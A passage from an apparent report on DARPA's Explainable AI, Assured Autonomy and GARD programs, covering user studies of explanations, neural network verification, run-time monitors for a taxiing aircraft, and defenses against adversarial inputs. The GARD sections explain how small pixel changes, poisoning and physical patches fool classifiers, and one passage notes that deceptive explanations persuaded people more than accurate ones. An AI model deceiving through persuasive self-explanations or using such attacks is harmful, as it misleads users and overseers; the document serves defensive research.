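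The retrospective gives the number of participants but no overall estimate of how much explanations helped them. DARPA could have let each team choose its task and still required all of them to report the same few outcomes, such as how often users followed correct and incorrect advice. Because it paid all eleven teams and the evaluator, it was in a better position to insist on this than almost anyone else in the field. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2025, when they met at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars, to work on what *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, calls reusable experimental designs for evaluating explanations.

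### The managers' verdict

The program's two managers wrote the retrospective with the head of its evaluation team and a DARPA contractor. They acknowledge that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and that researchers still need better measures of whether an explanation works. Their example is a doctor, who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague or a review board. They think the most effective teams combined computer science with experimental psychology or the study of how people use computers, which supports DARPA's decision to ask for both kinds of expertise.

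The most surprising conclusion is that explainability can improve a model's performance, as Berkeley's guided zoom technique did on a small scale. The idea is that training a system to give explanations provides it with additional guidance. For instance, a bird classifier that also has to name the markings on a wing is less able to rely on the background. The conclusion does not extend to every case, and it concerns only the accuracy of models. It does not mean that explanations help people make better decisions, which was the program's actual purpose.

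They are more confident that the program "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research. It is hard to say how much of that research would have happened anyway, because deep learning was spreading quickly and its opacity was an obvious problem.

The retrospective says that in 2015, when DARPA was planning the program, the press was full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming "AI apocalypse". By 2021, it says, that prospect had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". The remark has aged badly, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It was an aside, not a forecast, and many researchers would have agreed with it. Still, four years of close work with deep learning had not led the program's managers to expect that advanced AI would soon become an urgent concern again.

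### Do explanations help users?

Researchers outside the program have found a pattern much like Texas A&M's. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on actual understanding, trust and usability.

Most proposed methods are never tested on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. They counted only 128 of them, or 0.7 percent, as including a test on people. That figure is probably much too low, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" but not for "user study", one of the most common terms. An earlier review of 300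 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had involved users. Even so, most researchers had not followed the retrospective's main lesson about method, that user studies are the "gold standard".

Thirteen of the 128 papers also did not report how many people had taken part. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. DARPA's scoring system was meant to catch such weaknesses, which persisted elsewhere.

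Large language models have made explanations far more fluent, but not clearly more useful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 320 people. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, so the military was still studying DARPA's question nine years after the program began. Participants judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

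The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. People who read neutral ones followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction, but an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. About 30 percent of participants outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with 23 percent when the explanation was persuasive, though that difference was not statistically significant.

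The participants were not experts, and GPT-4o was an old model by the time the results appeared. Marusich and colleagues note that newer models came out before they finished collecting data, but after comparing those models' explanations with GPT-4o's, they did not expect substantially different results. The delay is still a practical problem for anyone who has to approve AI systems based on such experiments.

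A review of earlier work describes one experiment in which deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. This is a serious warning for safety, because it means that a model's convincing explanation of itself is weak evidence that the model is behaving well. Research into what happens inside language models, which became more prominent after the program ended, tries to avoid that problem.

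Explanations can still help. Marusich and colleagues mention a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions, and some of the same researchers had found earlier that it helps to tell people how uncertain a model is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks need different kinds of support. It also recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors, as well as how confident they feel. Oregon State's researchers similarly wrote in 2019 that one type of explanation does not fit all situations or all people.

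### Who uses the XAI Toolkit

The program left a public collection of its code, papers and other results, called XAITK. It combines a searchable repository of the teams' separate contributions with a common software framework. Kitware, the computer-vision company from the Berkeley team, develops XAITK's package for drawing saliency maps. Hu, Tunison and colleagues describe the package in *Xaitk-Saliency*.

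The best evidence of adoption comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Kitware had previously discussed the XAI Toolkit with the Joint AI Center, a predecessor of CDAO, as a possible part of the center's testing. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a February briefing, listed the toolkit among the office's tools for testing AI. By then the toolkit had become part of JATIC, a CDAO program that develops test software for use across the defense department. In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on it and on a second toolkit, which tests how well vision models perform under realistic changes to their images.

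This is a real transition because a military office outside DARPA paid to maintain the software more than three years after the program's scheduled end. It is less clear how many people use the software. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) describes wider adoption and a move into more operational settings as goals, and it does not name a military unit that relies on the toolkit. The work is also narrower than the original program and focuses on saliency maps for computer vision. Gunning designed XAI for analysts and operators, but the part the Pentagon kept funding is for specialists who test models.

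## Assured Autonomy and the verification of machines that learn, from 2017

DARPA started Assured Autonomy in 2017 to work out how to produce evidence that machines that learn will behave safely. Engineers need this evidence beforehand when a vehicle steers itself, because there may be no time for a person to use an explanation to decide whether to trust it.

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the program's public description, states that current assurance methods assume a system does not learn or evolve after deployment. A safety certificate stays valid for years because the software in service is the same software that engineers tested. If a learning-enabled component keeps updating itself, each update produces an untested system.

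Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that freezing the component before delivery solves only part of the problem. Darren Cofer led the program's team at Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers trace the code to the requirements and check that their tests have run all of it, because untested code may contain an unintended function. This check does not work for neural networks either, because a few tests can run all of a network's code without revealing much about its behavior.

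DARPA's proposed solution was "continual assurance". Engineers provisionally assure at design time that the system is safe and works correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance during operation as the system and its surroundings change.

### Set-up, managers and end date

DARPA (2017) announced the program on August 16, 2017, under program manager Sandeep Neema. It posted the call for proposals two days later, with a deadline of October 19, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2017), an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts. Neema's briefing for bidders, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), gave May 2018 as the planned kickoff date. The 18-month first phase had ended by late January 2020, so funded work must have begun by the end of July 2018. Work therefore started between eight and a half and eleven and a half months after the announcement, a delay similar to the nine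 months for Explainable AI.

Neema divided the work into four technical areas: design and verification, monitoring during operation, assurance cases, and test vehicles. He expected two vehicles, and DARPA ended up with three.

| Test vehicle | Leader of the evaluation | Research teams in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | Boeing | UC Berkeley; Collins Aerospace with Stanford, Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota; SGT |
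| Off-road military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania |

The software company Galois led another team, with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin.

DARPA barred the organizations that supplied the vehicles from developing assurance tools, so that none would judge its own methods. Still, Boeing and Northrop Grumman were testing their own platforms and were less independent than the Naval Research Laboratory had been in Explainable AI.

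Neema's briefing included targets, which he labeled as illustrations. Teams would go from assuring one or two simple learning-enabled components in the first phase to four to six complex ones in the third. Monitoring would use no more than 10 percent of a vehicle's computing resources, down from 50 percent. The number of physical trials needed, then 10,000 to 100,000, would fall by a factor of a thousand. The targets answered Heilmeier's question about exams well, but DARPA's public account of the first phase includes no results for any of them.

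DARPA planned to end the program in April 2022, after one 18-month phase and two 15-month phases, but does not seem to have announced when it actually closed. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still described the program in the present tense on May 9, 2022, and listed William Martin as its lead. Neema remained at DARPA until September of that year, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, so he could have advised his successor. He had spent more than six years at the agency and, unlike many program managers, was there for nearly all of his program.

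### Proving a limit on a network's output

Formal verification of a neural network proves that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. Suppose a tiny network receives one number, *x*, the distance in meters between an aircraft and the centerline of a runway. Negative values mean left and positive values mean right. The network has two neurons and calculates a braking command, *y*:

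h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each neuron is a ReLU, a common design that passes on a positive value and otherwise outputs zero. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Testing a thousand values of *x* would not prove this, because infinitely many others would remain untested.

The quickest method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

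Splitting the problem into cases gives a better answer. If *x* is zero or more, h₂ is zero and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, h₁ is zero and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the braking command never exceeds 1.

This method scales poorly because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons give up to about a million cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

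Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting by using straight lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. The lines add up to exactly 1, which proves the limit without splitting into cases. In a deeper network, the lines fit less well and the errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the verifier splits some neurons into cases and draws tighter lines for each case. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the field's annual competition, combines lines and splitting in this way (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

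The time needed to verify a network depends on its size and on how many of its neurons can switch on or off within the input range. If the range is narrow, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout, and even a large network may be practical to verify. But small networks can be hard to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks turns logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer, and no known method quickly solves every puzzle of that type.

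A proof also requires a mathematical statement of what the network should do, which is easy to write for a braking limit but not for recognizing a runway.

### Monitors that hand over to a safe fallback

The Collins team could not prove enough about a vision network, so they put it inside a system that could override it. A run-time monitor tracks the network and switches control to a simpler, safer behavior when it detects signs of a problem. Monitors can check whether an input resembles the training data, whether the network's internal activity is unusual, whether its output is plausible, or whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule.

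Collins built a system that estimated a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centerline in three independent ways, using GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors. GPS was the preferred source, but the system checked the aircraft's position with whichever estimate was most reliable at the time, then commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down gave the network time to recover and avoided unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor determined when the network's input was familiar enough again for the network to resume.

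The team tested this at four in the afternoon with a network it had deliberately trained badly, using only morning images. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

Cofer also raises the main doubt about the approach: whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network itself. Taxiing is a favorable case because a monitor can check the network's output against GPS and an aircraft on the ground can stop. The second phase moved on to collision avoidance in the air, where an aircraft cannot stop, and the fallback was a conventional route planner. Software predicted whether the network's route and the planner's route would each keep a safe distance from the other aircraft, then chose between them.

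### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It starts with a claim, such as "the aircraft will not leave the side of the runway", divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The argument has to address every way the claim could fail. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), a later study that uses the taxiing example, lists two of the many possibilities. The controller could steer away from the centerline for no reason, or the runway markings could be invisible.

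Assured Autonomy added a link between the argument and the monitors. Much of the evidence about a learning-enabled component holds only under certain conditions. Simulations may show that a network works well in daylight, for instance, but not whether it works at dusk. A dynamic assurance case records that condition, and a monitor checks it during operation. When the condition no longer holds, the claim is no longer supported, which is grounds for the vehicle to slow down or stop.

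An assurance case is a sensible way to combine proofs, tests and monitors, none of which is sufficient alone. But people still have to identify the hazards, and if they overlook one, the case can look complete and still be wrong.

### The taxiing aircraft

The best-documented demonstration of how easily that can happen involved TaxiNet, an experimental system built by Boeing. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centerline, and a conventional controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the line.

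Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the taxiing system with VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit that searches for conditions under which a system fails. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where to look for failures. They connected VerifAI to a flight simulator and varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft could start up to 8 meters from the centerline. It had to come within 1.5 meters of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

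In more than 4,000 simulated runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55 percent of the time, and in 9 percent of runs it left the runway. When the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimates, it passed the cases that had failed, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

The researchers then looked for the causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning and at a point where a crossing runway hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the runway was bright and easy to see. They noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared.

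Finally, they retrained the network on new images, keeping the training set the same size:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

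The last network was better at the intersection but worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, simply adding intersection pictures to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82 to 73 percent. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14 percent failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy.

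VerifAI worked as an assurance tool should, finding realistic failures, helping researchers explain them and leading to a large improvement. However, because it works by searching systematically for failures, it cannot prove that none remain.

The teams also tried their methods on a small real aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the system detected an obstacle and steered around it, and it stopped the aircraft when something obscured the camera. HRL's software helped an off-road vehicle find and avoid obstacles. An underwater vehicle inspected seafloor equipment without a map and combined what would normally be several missions into one. DARPA gives no failure rates for any of these trials. Neema said important work remained before the technologies could be eligible for real-world use.

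Formal verification found a flaw in the later collision-avoidance network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that the verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction. But the network did not turn the aircraft away when the other one was approaching and already at the minimum distance. This network received a few numbers about the two aircraft instead of camera images, which made it much easier to analyze.

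### How large a network can verifiers handle?

In 2026 the largest network in the verification competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Each property was that the classifier would give the same answer for one particular image if certain pixels, or in some cases all of them, changed within set limits.

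This figure is misleading on its own, because verifiers can fail on much smaller networks. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as large language models. They were at least 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16 and classified only about 60 percent of images correctly. The allowed change in brightness was one step on a 255-step scale, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. The organizers did not penalize any of its answers, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark is poor at detecting false reports of success.

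Wider networks can also be harder to verify. When one research group widened an image classifier, the number of properties that α,β-CROWN failed to settle within 1,000 seconds rose from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000. Width made no difference for a pair of networks trained to withstand larger changes.

Verification tools have improved on the kind of problem DARPA chose. Verifiers once took from seconds to days to check each property of ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Good tools now solve many of these problems in about two seconds. The competition also includes a taxiing controller with 203,000 parameters, and most of the tools that tried it solved all 60 of its problems. Researchers made this possible by attaching a second network that generates runway pictures from four numbers, so the verifier has to consider only those numbers instead of every pixel.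 The proofs cover only the pictures the generator can produce, which may not include everything a real camera sees.

The best frontier language models are thousands of times larger than VGG-16, and they are also hard to verify because nobody has a mathematical definition of an honest answer. For an image classifier, engineers can specify that the label should not change when a few pixels do. The competition's language benchmark tests small filters, each with 128 hidden neurons, that classify sentences after a language model has turned them into numbers. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions about these filters and found counterexamples for 662 of them.

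The field is still active. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent write it over two months. AI can evidently help people build verification tools faster, which is encouraging for safety research, although Vibecheck has much the same scaling limits as its competitors.

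### Adoption by regulators, industry and the services

DARPA promised public tools, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) offers them with documentation, examples and a web interface, though their publication does not show that anyone has adopted them.

Aviation regulators provide better evidence. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Collins published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report on how formal methods could help certify machine learning. They tried the methods on a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. Collins wanted the agency to recognize formal methods as an acceptable way to meet some certification objectives. Meanwhile, industry committees in the United States and Europe were drafting a standard, AS6983, that would require developers to look for unintended behavior in trained networks.

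Cofer thought in 2023 that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for the most critical functions. He did not expect complex vision networks, such as the program's best-known test case, TaxiNet, to meet the requirements yet.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to DARPA. Cofer's team worked on both Assured Autonomy and the European project, so the program probably contributed expertise. But the Air Force Research Laboratory had published a study of run-time assurance in 2013, and a standard for using it in unmanned aircraft already existed when the program began. The competition's verifiers come from many universities and have several sources of funding, including a later DARPA program that combines learning with logical reasoning.

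The clearest sign of military interest comes from the same Air Force laboratory. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studies a neural autopilot for an unmanned aircraft that flies in formation with a piloted one. Run-time monitors prevent collisions and keep the unmanned aircraft inside a permitted area. One of the researchers worked at Galois, which led an Assured Autonomy team. Continued research by a military laboratory is weaker evidence of adoption than a service certifying or fielding an aircraft with these methods.

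### DARPA's push for its older tools

The tools from HACMS, DARPA's earlier program on software that attackers cannot break into, are a useful comparison. They apply to conventional software, for which proofs work much better than for machines that learn, and they passed a test on a helicopter in 2017. If good results were enough to get such tools adopted, the military should have adopted these quickly.

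Albon (2025) reports in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* that some of DARPA's formal-methods tools had entered official military programs, but that adoption was limited. Kathleen Fisher, who had designed HACMS and by then ran DARPA's information office, blamed "learned helplessness" in the defense department. In her view, officials had come to see software flaws as unavoidable and paid billions of dollars to fix them after attacks.

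Assured Autonomy's tools would probably have spread slowly even if they had worked on large networks. Military program offices have schedules to meet and little reason to change how their contractors write software. DARPA can pay for research and demonstrations, but it does not run those offices.

In 2025 the agency tried to overcome this with money and practical help. Through its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, DARPA pays to move the tools into the military services and is preparing a guide to best practices. It also says that the Air Force will use formal methods in its program for the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Daigle (2025), in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, reports that more than 300 people from government, industry and universities attended a June meeting on adoption. In September DARPA invited defense contractors to team up with toolmakers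 for 18-month projects. According to HigherGov's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025), the teams must compare results before and after they introduce the tools, which could give other program offices their first figures on whether switching is worth the cost.

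## GARD and the defense of machine learning against deceptive inputs, from 2019

Assured Autonomy's researchers found accidental failures, such as an aircraft's own shadow confusing its vision system. DARPA's next assurance program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with failures that people cause on purpose. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA's launch announcement of February 6, 2019, quotes program manager Hava Siegelmann as saying that researchers had "rushed ahead" with machine learning and paid little attention to its weaknesses. The announcement gives the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human driver would still have seen a stop sign.

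### How small changes fool a classifier

Many tiny changes to a picture can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a simple classifier takes pictures made of 3,000 color values, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the picture "tank" if the total is above zero. One photograph scores 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights lowers the values that have positive weights by 0.02 and raises the others by 0.02. Each change is about five steps on the 255-step scale computers use for brightness, so a viewer would hardly notice. But the score falls by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the classifier no longer labels the photograph "tank".

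In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the deep network and can calculate which way to change each pixel to fool it, make a small change, and calculate again. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the system and observe its answers. In a blind attack, the attacker cannot query the target at all, so they alter the picture using a different model and hope it also fools the target, which it often does.

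Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning, or change the physical scene in front of the camera. Physical attacks matter in practice because the attacker needs no access to the system.

The most promising defense in 2019 was adversarial training. DARPA called one version the "Madry defense", after the researcher Aleksander Madry. It works as follows:

1. Take a training picture.
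2. Search for the small change that most increases the model's error.
3. Adjust the model so that it classifies the changed picture correctly.
4. Repeat for the rest of the training set, many times over.

In mathematical terms, training looks for the model settings θ that minimize the average, over all training pictures, of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no value in δ is larger than ε

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, δ the attacker's change, ε the largest change allowed to any one color value and L the model's error. The method prepares the model for the worst change within the limit, so the defense does not depend on which algorithm an attacker uses to find that change.

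DARPA saw that adversarial training was slow, because every training step includes an attack, and that it protected a model only against the type of change its designers had chosen. For example, a model that can withstand slight changes to every pixel may still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the sticker changes a few pixels a great deal.

### What DARPA asked for

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), appeared on February 12. It describes an arms race in which researchers published a defense, others broke it, and the field grew pessimistic about whether defenders could ever catch up. DARPA had three aims:

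- a theory of what makes models vulnerable and how to measure it;
- general defenses that work against broad classes of attack;
- a test system that shows which defense works best in a given situation.

It refused to fund work on defenses against a single attack.

GARD was to last 48 months, in three phases. In the first 12 months, the teams would defend systems with one sensor, such as a camera. The second phase would last 18 months and add systems with several sensors of the same kind. The third, also 18 months long, would combine different kinds, such as video with sound, and introduce defenses that adapt during an attack. The attacks would also become harder to defend against, with black-box attacks in the second phase and white-box attacks in the third.

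DARPA told bidders to assume a start on December 1, 2019, 292 days after the call for proposals and nearly three weeks longer than the wait for Explainable AI. Bidders had 58 days to write their proposals, which left almost eight months for choosing the teams and signing agreements. It is not clear whether work began on time. Intel and Georgia Tech announced their selection only in April 2020, as Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* reported. Intel, the team's prime contractor, described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The announcement came 14 months after the call, but companies sometimes publicize a contract well after starting work.

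DARPA separated the teams developing defenses from those testing them. It planned several awards for theory and defenses but only one for the test system, and no organization could win both kinds. A government evaluator would design the test scenarios and use that system to run the evaluations. This was a better arrangement than in Assured Autonomy, where Boeing and Northrop Grumman led evaluations on their own vehicles.

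### What the program left out

Every team that built defenses had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. Text was optional, as were infrared and lidar, although GARD later funded some work on language models. These priorities were reasonable in early 2019, when almost all research on deceptive inputs concerned images. DARPA was trying to broaden the field, since by its account nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system or a defense against one.

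DARPA also left out data theft, attacks on privacy and ordinary cybersecurity. It treated GARD as basic research and did not allow attacks on military systems or the use of military datasets. Even after a good result, the armed forces would therefore still have to find out whether the defense worked on their own sensors.

A more serious limit was that DARPA tested defenses only against published attacks, while a real attacker can study a particular defense and design an attack for it. DARPA barred the teams from developing new attacks, though the examiners could adapt published ones to a scenario and had to add others as they appeared. The rule did give the teams a common test and kept DARPA from paying for new ways to break AI systems.

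RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, shows how much this can matter. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. One defense from 2020 kept 18.5 percent accuracy against AutoAttack but only 7.4 percent when examiners ran some of the attacks more persistently. Another fell from 71.3 to 64.2 percent when they added attack images made using a related model. Four other published defenses kept less than 2 percent accuracy even against AutoAttack. Researchers presumably believed all of these defenses worked when they published them.

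### From Siegelmann to Draper

Siegelmann, who wrote the call and launched the program, was interested in what biology could contribute. She compared the broad defenses she wanted to an immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. DARPA invited ideas from biology but told bidders that resemblance to biology would not count as evidence that a defense worked.

Bruce Draper had taken over by December 2021, and DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's testing office, still listed him as project lead in May 2022. Alvaro Velasquez may have been a third manager. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) quotes him, as a DARPA program manager, on the program's aims, but it does not say that he ran the program and gets its starting date wrong.

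Draper preferred the comparison with cryptography, where specialists publish their methods and invite everyone to attack them. He put more emphasis on one of the program's original aims, helping researchers test defenses properly. DARPA does not appear to have said whether either manager dropped a team, moved money or rewrote a target, so GARD provides little evidence about how freely DARPA managers use their power to change course.

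### Two measures of success

DARPA gave GARD numerical targets, which Explainable AI had lacked. They depend on four accuracy figures:

- N is the accuracy of the undefended system when nobody attacks it.
- P is its accuracy under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing defense, the baseline.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

The first measure, the Defense Figure of Merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers:

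DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

A score of 0 means that the defense achieved nothing, and a score of 1 means that the attack no longer has any effect on accuracy. The second measure, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, compares what the new defense recovers with what the old one did:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Any score above 1 is an improvement.

Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time, and an attack reduces this to 10 percent. Under the same attack, accuracy is 40 percent with the baseline defense and 50 percent with the new one. The attack removes 80 percentage points and the new defense recovers 40 of them, so DFOM is 40/80, or 0.5. The baseline recovers 30, so DIBD is 40/30, or 1.33. These scores would just have met both of DARPA's targets for the first phase.

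| Teams had to exceed | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFOM, all inputs | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| DIBD, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| DIBD, audio and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

The measures are simple and useful, but each has a weakness. DFOM depends on the strength of the attack. If a weak attack lowers accuracy only from 90 to 80 percent, a defense that brings it back to 88 percent scores 0.8, but that score is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against a serious attacker. DFOM also doesn't measure how well the defended system works when nobody is attacking it. In the example above, a defense needs only 34 percent accuracy under attack to reach the first target of 0.3, and it would still pass if its accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen from 90 to 40 percent. DARPA planned to consider other measures, including computing time, energy use and errors in detecting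 attacks, but it did not set targets for them.

### Targets that a perfect defense could miss

DIBD has a ceiling, which DARPA seems to have overlooked. A defense is meant to restore the accuracy that an attack has taken away, so M should not exceed N. DARPA itself describes M = N as a perfect defense. Putting N in place of M gives the highest possible score:

DIBD ≤ (N − P) / (B − P)

In the example, the ceiling is 80/30, or 2.67. A perfect defense would fail to meet the final image target of 3.

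The ceiling is 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM, so it falls as the baseline improves. A score above 3 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, and the final audio and video target of 100 is possible only if it recovers less than 1 percent.

On a standard set of pictures, the defense that DARPA suggested as a baseline was already too accurate for GARD's target to be reachable. The main RobustBench leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs, and lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 of 255 steps. An undefended classifier is right 94.78 percent of the time on the original pictures and 0 percent under attack. The baseline, the Madry defense from 2018, is right 44.04 percent of the time under attack. Even a defense that kept the full 94.78 percent under attack would therefore be only 2.15 times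 as accurate as the baseline. GARD used larger datasets and different attacks, for which the baseline may have been weaker and more improvement possible, so the target was not necessarily impossible in the program's own tests.

DARPA probably set a target of 100 for audio and video because it expected the baseline in those areas to be almost worthless. But dividing by a number close to zero produces unstable scores. If N is 90 and P is 10, the maximum score is 160 with a baseline accuracy of 10.5 percent, but 80 with 11 percent. A difference of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, would decide whether anyone could reach the target. If the baseline achieved nothing, DIBD would be undefined because the divisor would be zero.

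M can exceed the ceiling, N, only if the defended model is a better model overall, for instance because its developers trained it on far more data. That would be a welcome result, but it would not be an improvement in defense.

The rule for deciding whether a team had met a target was also unclear. DARPA wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs, which could mean that nine samples in ten had to reach the target, or only one in ten. DARPA could have corrected such errors once the program was running, and the additional measures gave the manager some discretion. Still, numerical exams are supposed to be a strength of the DARPA model, and a short calculation would have shown that this one needed more work.

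### Armory and the 2021 release

On December 21, 2021, about halfway through the planned schedule, DARPA released GARD's test system and other tools to the public. DARPA (2021) credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with building them together.

The test system is called Armory. A researcher supplies a defended model and chooses a scenario, which sets the task and the kind of attacker. Armory then runs known attacks against the model and measures how well it performs. Rerunning the test with a different scenario helps reveal defenses that work only under the exact conditions their designers planned for. Others can repeat the test, so they do not have to rely on the designers' own report.

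Armory takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, a free library for the programming language Python. ART predates GARD, which paid to extend it. It covers four types of attack:

- Evasion alters an input to get a wrong answer, as in the stop sign example.
- Poisoning corrupts the training data.
- Extraction copies a model by questioning it.
- Inference uncovers private information about the data a model learned from.

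The last two were outside GARD's own research, so the toolbox is broader than the program.

A third resource, APRICOT, is a dataset for testing patches, the printed patterns that make detection software miss an object or misidentify it. Defenses against patches are hard to compare because results depend on distance, angle and light, and no two laboratories will photograph the same scene. A shared dataset lets everyone test against the same patches in the same surroundings.

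Google contributed a set of "test dummies" to address the mistakes researchers make when they test their own work. These are defenses that represent popular ideas and that Google knew to be broken. Researchers practice by trying to find out why each one fails. According to DARPA, researchers often believed that a defense would work against a range of attacks, then discovered that a minor variation defeated it.

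These tools were the most durable part of the plan, because a good test remains useful after the defenses it was built for have failed. Their effect on the field is harder to judge. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for this kind of robustness. RobustBench is easier to use and gives every model a single comparable score, but it covers only digital changes to still images. In 2019, DARPA had criticized this sort of test as too simple to reveal much about security. Armory was closer to what a military user needs, but researchers mostly kept comparing their work on the simpler test.

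### How the program ended

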